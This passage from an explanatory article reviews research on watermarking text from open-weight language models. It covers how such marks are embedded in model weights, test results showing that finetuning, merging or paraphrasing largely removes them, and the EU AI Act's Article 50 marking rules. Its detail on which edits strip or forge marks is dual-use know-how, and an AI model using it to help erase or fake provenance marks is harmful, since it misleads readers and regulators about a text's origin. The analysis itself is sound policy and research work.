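A developer can instead change the model's parameters, or weights, so that its ordinary output carries the mark. One way is distillation, which trains the model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself until it favours green tokens on its own. Another is to edit the weights directly. GaussMark adds small random numbers to some of the weights and later checks whether a text fits those numbers better than expected by chance. Unremovable adds a component to the model's last layer that gives every token a fixed random bonus or penalty. Users can easily remove this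 component, because popular open models don't have one and can run without it.

Gloaguen and colleagues argue that such a mark must also be durable, meaning a detector can still find it after people modify the model. Most people who modify open models do so to run them on a smaller computer or add knowledge of their subject, rather than to attack a watermark. Hugging Face hosts almost 200,000 models, many of them edited versions of others.

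The researchers tested four common modifications on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Quantization stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Merging combines the weights of two models. Finetuning trains the model further on new text. After each change, the model wrote 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows how many the detector recognised at a false positive rate of 5%.

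| Change to the model | Distilled red-green watermark | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% | – |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Finetuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Finetuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
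| Finetuning on maths problems, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

These figures make the watermarks look better than they are, since they allow a 5% false positive rate, fifty times the highest rate that Jovanović's group had earlier considered worth testing. A detector that flagged 5% of texts at random would catch 5% of the watermarked ones, so a 22% detection rate is close to useless.

Quantization and pruning are designed to leave the model's output almost unchanged, and they preserve the watermark too. Finetuning on ordinary text weakens it, because green tokens are no more common in that text than chance would predict, and the model gradually loses its bias toward them. The maths row looks better partly because the test passages were general prose. Detection fell significantly further on maths text, which the model had just been finetuned on.

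More training on watermarked text helps the watermark survive finetuning somewhat better. The researchers tested this on a small GPT-2 model, using about 9 billion tokens for distillation instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of finetuning on web text, the detector caught 63% of passages instead of 47%, at a false positive rate of 1%. They note that this would be expensive for a large model and often still wouldn't be enough.

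They worry less about spoofing with open models, because a user with full control of one can usually get it to write harmful text that carries a genuine watermark. A positive result can therefore suggest which model wrote a text, but not whether the developer's safeguards would have allowed it.

### Newer methods

Developers have since made these marks harder to remove. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, estimate which changes to the weights would erase the mark and train the model to withstand them. Their detector caught 70% of texts after 300 steps of finetuning and 37% after 1,500, again at a 5% false positive rate. The best earlier methods in their comparison caught 48% and 23%, respectively. *MarkTune* (2025), which builds on GaussMark, describes its mark as very robust to attacks on open weights.

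Three of Jovanović's former co-authors worked without him on *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). Their method temporarily merges the model with its unmarked original at every training step and trains the merged version to carry the mark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average. After finetuning, detection at a 1% false positive rate still fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the finetuning, and to 28–40% on other text.

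The strongest recent candidate is *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026), which builds a fixed set of green lists into the model's last layer. The meaning of the preceding text determines which lists apply, so a paraphrase tends to keep the same green tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught at least 99% of unedited texts and 79–91% of texts that another model had paraphrased. After a Llama model was finetuned on instructions, its news-style text was still fully detectable, but detection of its answers to instructions fell to 70%.

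Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested OpenStamp on shorter texts in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. The watermark survived quantization and light pruning, with detection rates of 86–95%. After 500 steps of LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, the rates were 29% for a Llama model and 12% for a Mistral model. The passages were only 64 tokens long, and detection would probably be better on longer texts, where any watermark is easier to find. The researchers also derived an upper limit on the share of marked texts the detector could miss, but the limit was 100% for every modification they tested, so it doesn't guarantee that any marked text would be detected.

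OpenStamp also lacks two advantages of the original red-green watermark. Its detector compares how likely a text is under the marked and unmarked models, so the developer has to keep the unmarked model secret and can't use OpenStamp on a model whose original weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the developer can't calculate the false positive rate in advance, because the typical score of an unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

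Jovanović has also worked on watermarks for narrower uses. *Ward* (2024) helps data owners find out whether a chatbot that looks up documents before answering is using theirs. The owner watermarks the documents, asks the chatbot ordinary questions and looks for traces of the mark in the combined answers. *Ward* was the only method that worked consistently in the harder of two test settings. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), which Jovanović co-authored with Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, trains a model to watermark its answers on a single topic so that the owner can later recognise the model by questioning it. In image watermarking, the tokens often change when the detector converts the finished picture back into tokens, so Jovanović and colleagues retrained the software that does the conversion and added a second signal that helps the detector realign an edited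 picture. In the first two cases, the person checking can collect as many answers as the test needs, while a teacher checking a suspicious essay has only that one text.

### What Article 50 requires

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark project that Jovanović co-authored, shows how hard it is to turn the AI Act into tests. It found that none of 12 language models fully complied and that some requirements were too vague to measure. For example, the Act calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability" without specifying how much is appropriate. Guldimann and colleagues accept that laws leave such gaps on purpose so that judges can use discretion, but engineers still have to choose a threshold they can test.

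Article 50(2), the Act's marking rule, raises the same difficulty. Companies that provide AI systems generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Companies may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

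The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission. The law firm Faegre Drinker attributes this transition period to an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the regulation was published on 24 July. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

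Companies can find the details in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Other companies have to convince national authorities that their own measures are good enough.

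Under the Code, most content needs two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text in a PDF or Word file can carry metadata, but free-form text copied from a chat window can't, so a watermark alone is enough for it. Very short texts are exempt, but anything longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, needs a watermark, even though according to the Code it may be less reliable than in a very long text.

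By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code on marking, according to the European Commission's list. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which develop leading Chinese open-weight models, aren't on it. Article 50 still applies to companies that haven't signed if they offer an AI system in the EU.

### The Code against the test results

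The papers that Jovanović co-authored all predate the Code and don't comment on it. What follows is therefore inference from the test results.

The gap between the requirements and what text watermarks can do is widest for paraphrasing. Measure 3.3 lists paraphrasing, along with word substitution and translating a text back and forth, among the "typical processing operations" that a mark should withstand, rather than as an attack. Yet in the Zurich tests, an ordinary paraphraser removed SynthID-Text, the best-known text watermark in use, from over 90% of long texts. Free-form text has no second layer to fall back on, so SynthID-Text would not meet a strict reading of the measure.

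SelfHash usually survived paraphrasing in long texts, and OpenStamp did in shorter ones. This weakens a defence Google could offer, that the Code only demands robustness "to the extent technically feasible". But SelfHash was also easy to forge, while Google's SynthID-Text sacrificed resistance to paraphrasing and proved much harder to forge. The Code calls for resistance to both paraphrasing and forgery without ranking them, so each company can decide which to sacrifice. A regulator should accept Google's choice if it cares about false attribution, but not if it mainly wants to find AI text.

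Measure 3.2 calls for low error rates across texts of different lengths and subjects but sets no maximum. At 200 tokens, the false-positive rate a company chooses greatly affects how many watermarked texts its detector catches. If somebody replaces 30% of the tokens in texts carrying the red-green watermark from the first section, with a context size of one, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary text in 1,000 would still catch about half of the edited texts. One that wrongly flags only one in a million would catch fewer than one in ten. A company could report either result as reliable, since the Code lets signatories use their own internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

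The Code addresses forgery by requiring signatories to assess attacks that copy a mark and to measure whether their detector can identify tampering with a mark "to misrepresent the origin of the content". The Zurich test for forged watermarks does something similar, but it needs a few thousand tokens to be reliable. For a forged threat of 200 tokens, a provider would do better with a log of everything its model has written. The Code allows logging as an optional addition to a watermark, but not as a substitute.

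If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise content that the company marked earlier. This rule may make forgery easier, because retiring a stolen key wouldn't stop forgers from using it.

Under Measure 2.1, companies must normally offer the public a free detector. For free-form text, they may restrict access to verified experts, including authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, until better detectors are available. As with Google's text detector, this hinders forgers but also prevents ordinary readers from checking text, and a teacher may have to get access through a school. The protection depends on how carefully companies verify these experts, who are entitled to unlimited free checks. A forger who gained access would need only a few checks, which would probably go unnoticed.

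Open-weight models are the largest gap in watermarking, and the law also leaves them partly uncovered. Article 50 applies to AI systems rather than models, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) keep open-source systems within Article 50 but distinguish them from components such as models, according to another firm, Reed Smith. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's open model therefore has to mark its text, while a developer that only published the weights apparently doesn't. The Code encourages model developers to build in a watermark but doesn't require it.

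The rule can still work for the company with the chatbot, because the company controls how the text is generated and can add an ordinary watermark as it does so. But someone who runs the same model at home can produce unmarked text, and even a developer who voluntarily put a mark into the weights couldn't count on it surviving finetuning.

### Incentives, and the position in the United States

Liu and colleagues argued instead, in October 2025, that misaligned incentives hold back adoption. A company that marks its text risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't, while much of the benefit goes to teachers, editors and online platforms. This explains a reluctance to use watermarks that the technical weaknesses shown in the attack papers don't justify on their own. Google showed in 2024 that a watermark need not noticeably reduce quality or speed, and a mark that people can remove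 still works on text they leave alone.

Article 50 changes these incentives because competitors in the EU now face the same duty and fines. But it gives companies less reason to choose a good watermark than to adopt one at all. A company that designs its own tests can pass them with a watermark that an ordinary paraphraser removes, and it has little to gain from publishing the failures. If incentives were the main obstacle, text watermarks should become common in Europe during 2027. Wider use wouldn't make them harder to remove or forge, which is the problem Jovanović studies.

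US law puts much less pressure on companies to mark AI text than EU law, which requires marking for chatbots offered in the EU. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it doesn't cover text. President Biden's 2023 executive order never required private companies to mark text and is no longer in force.
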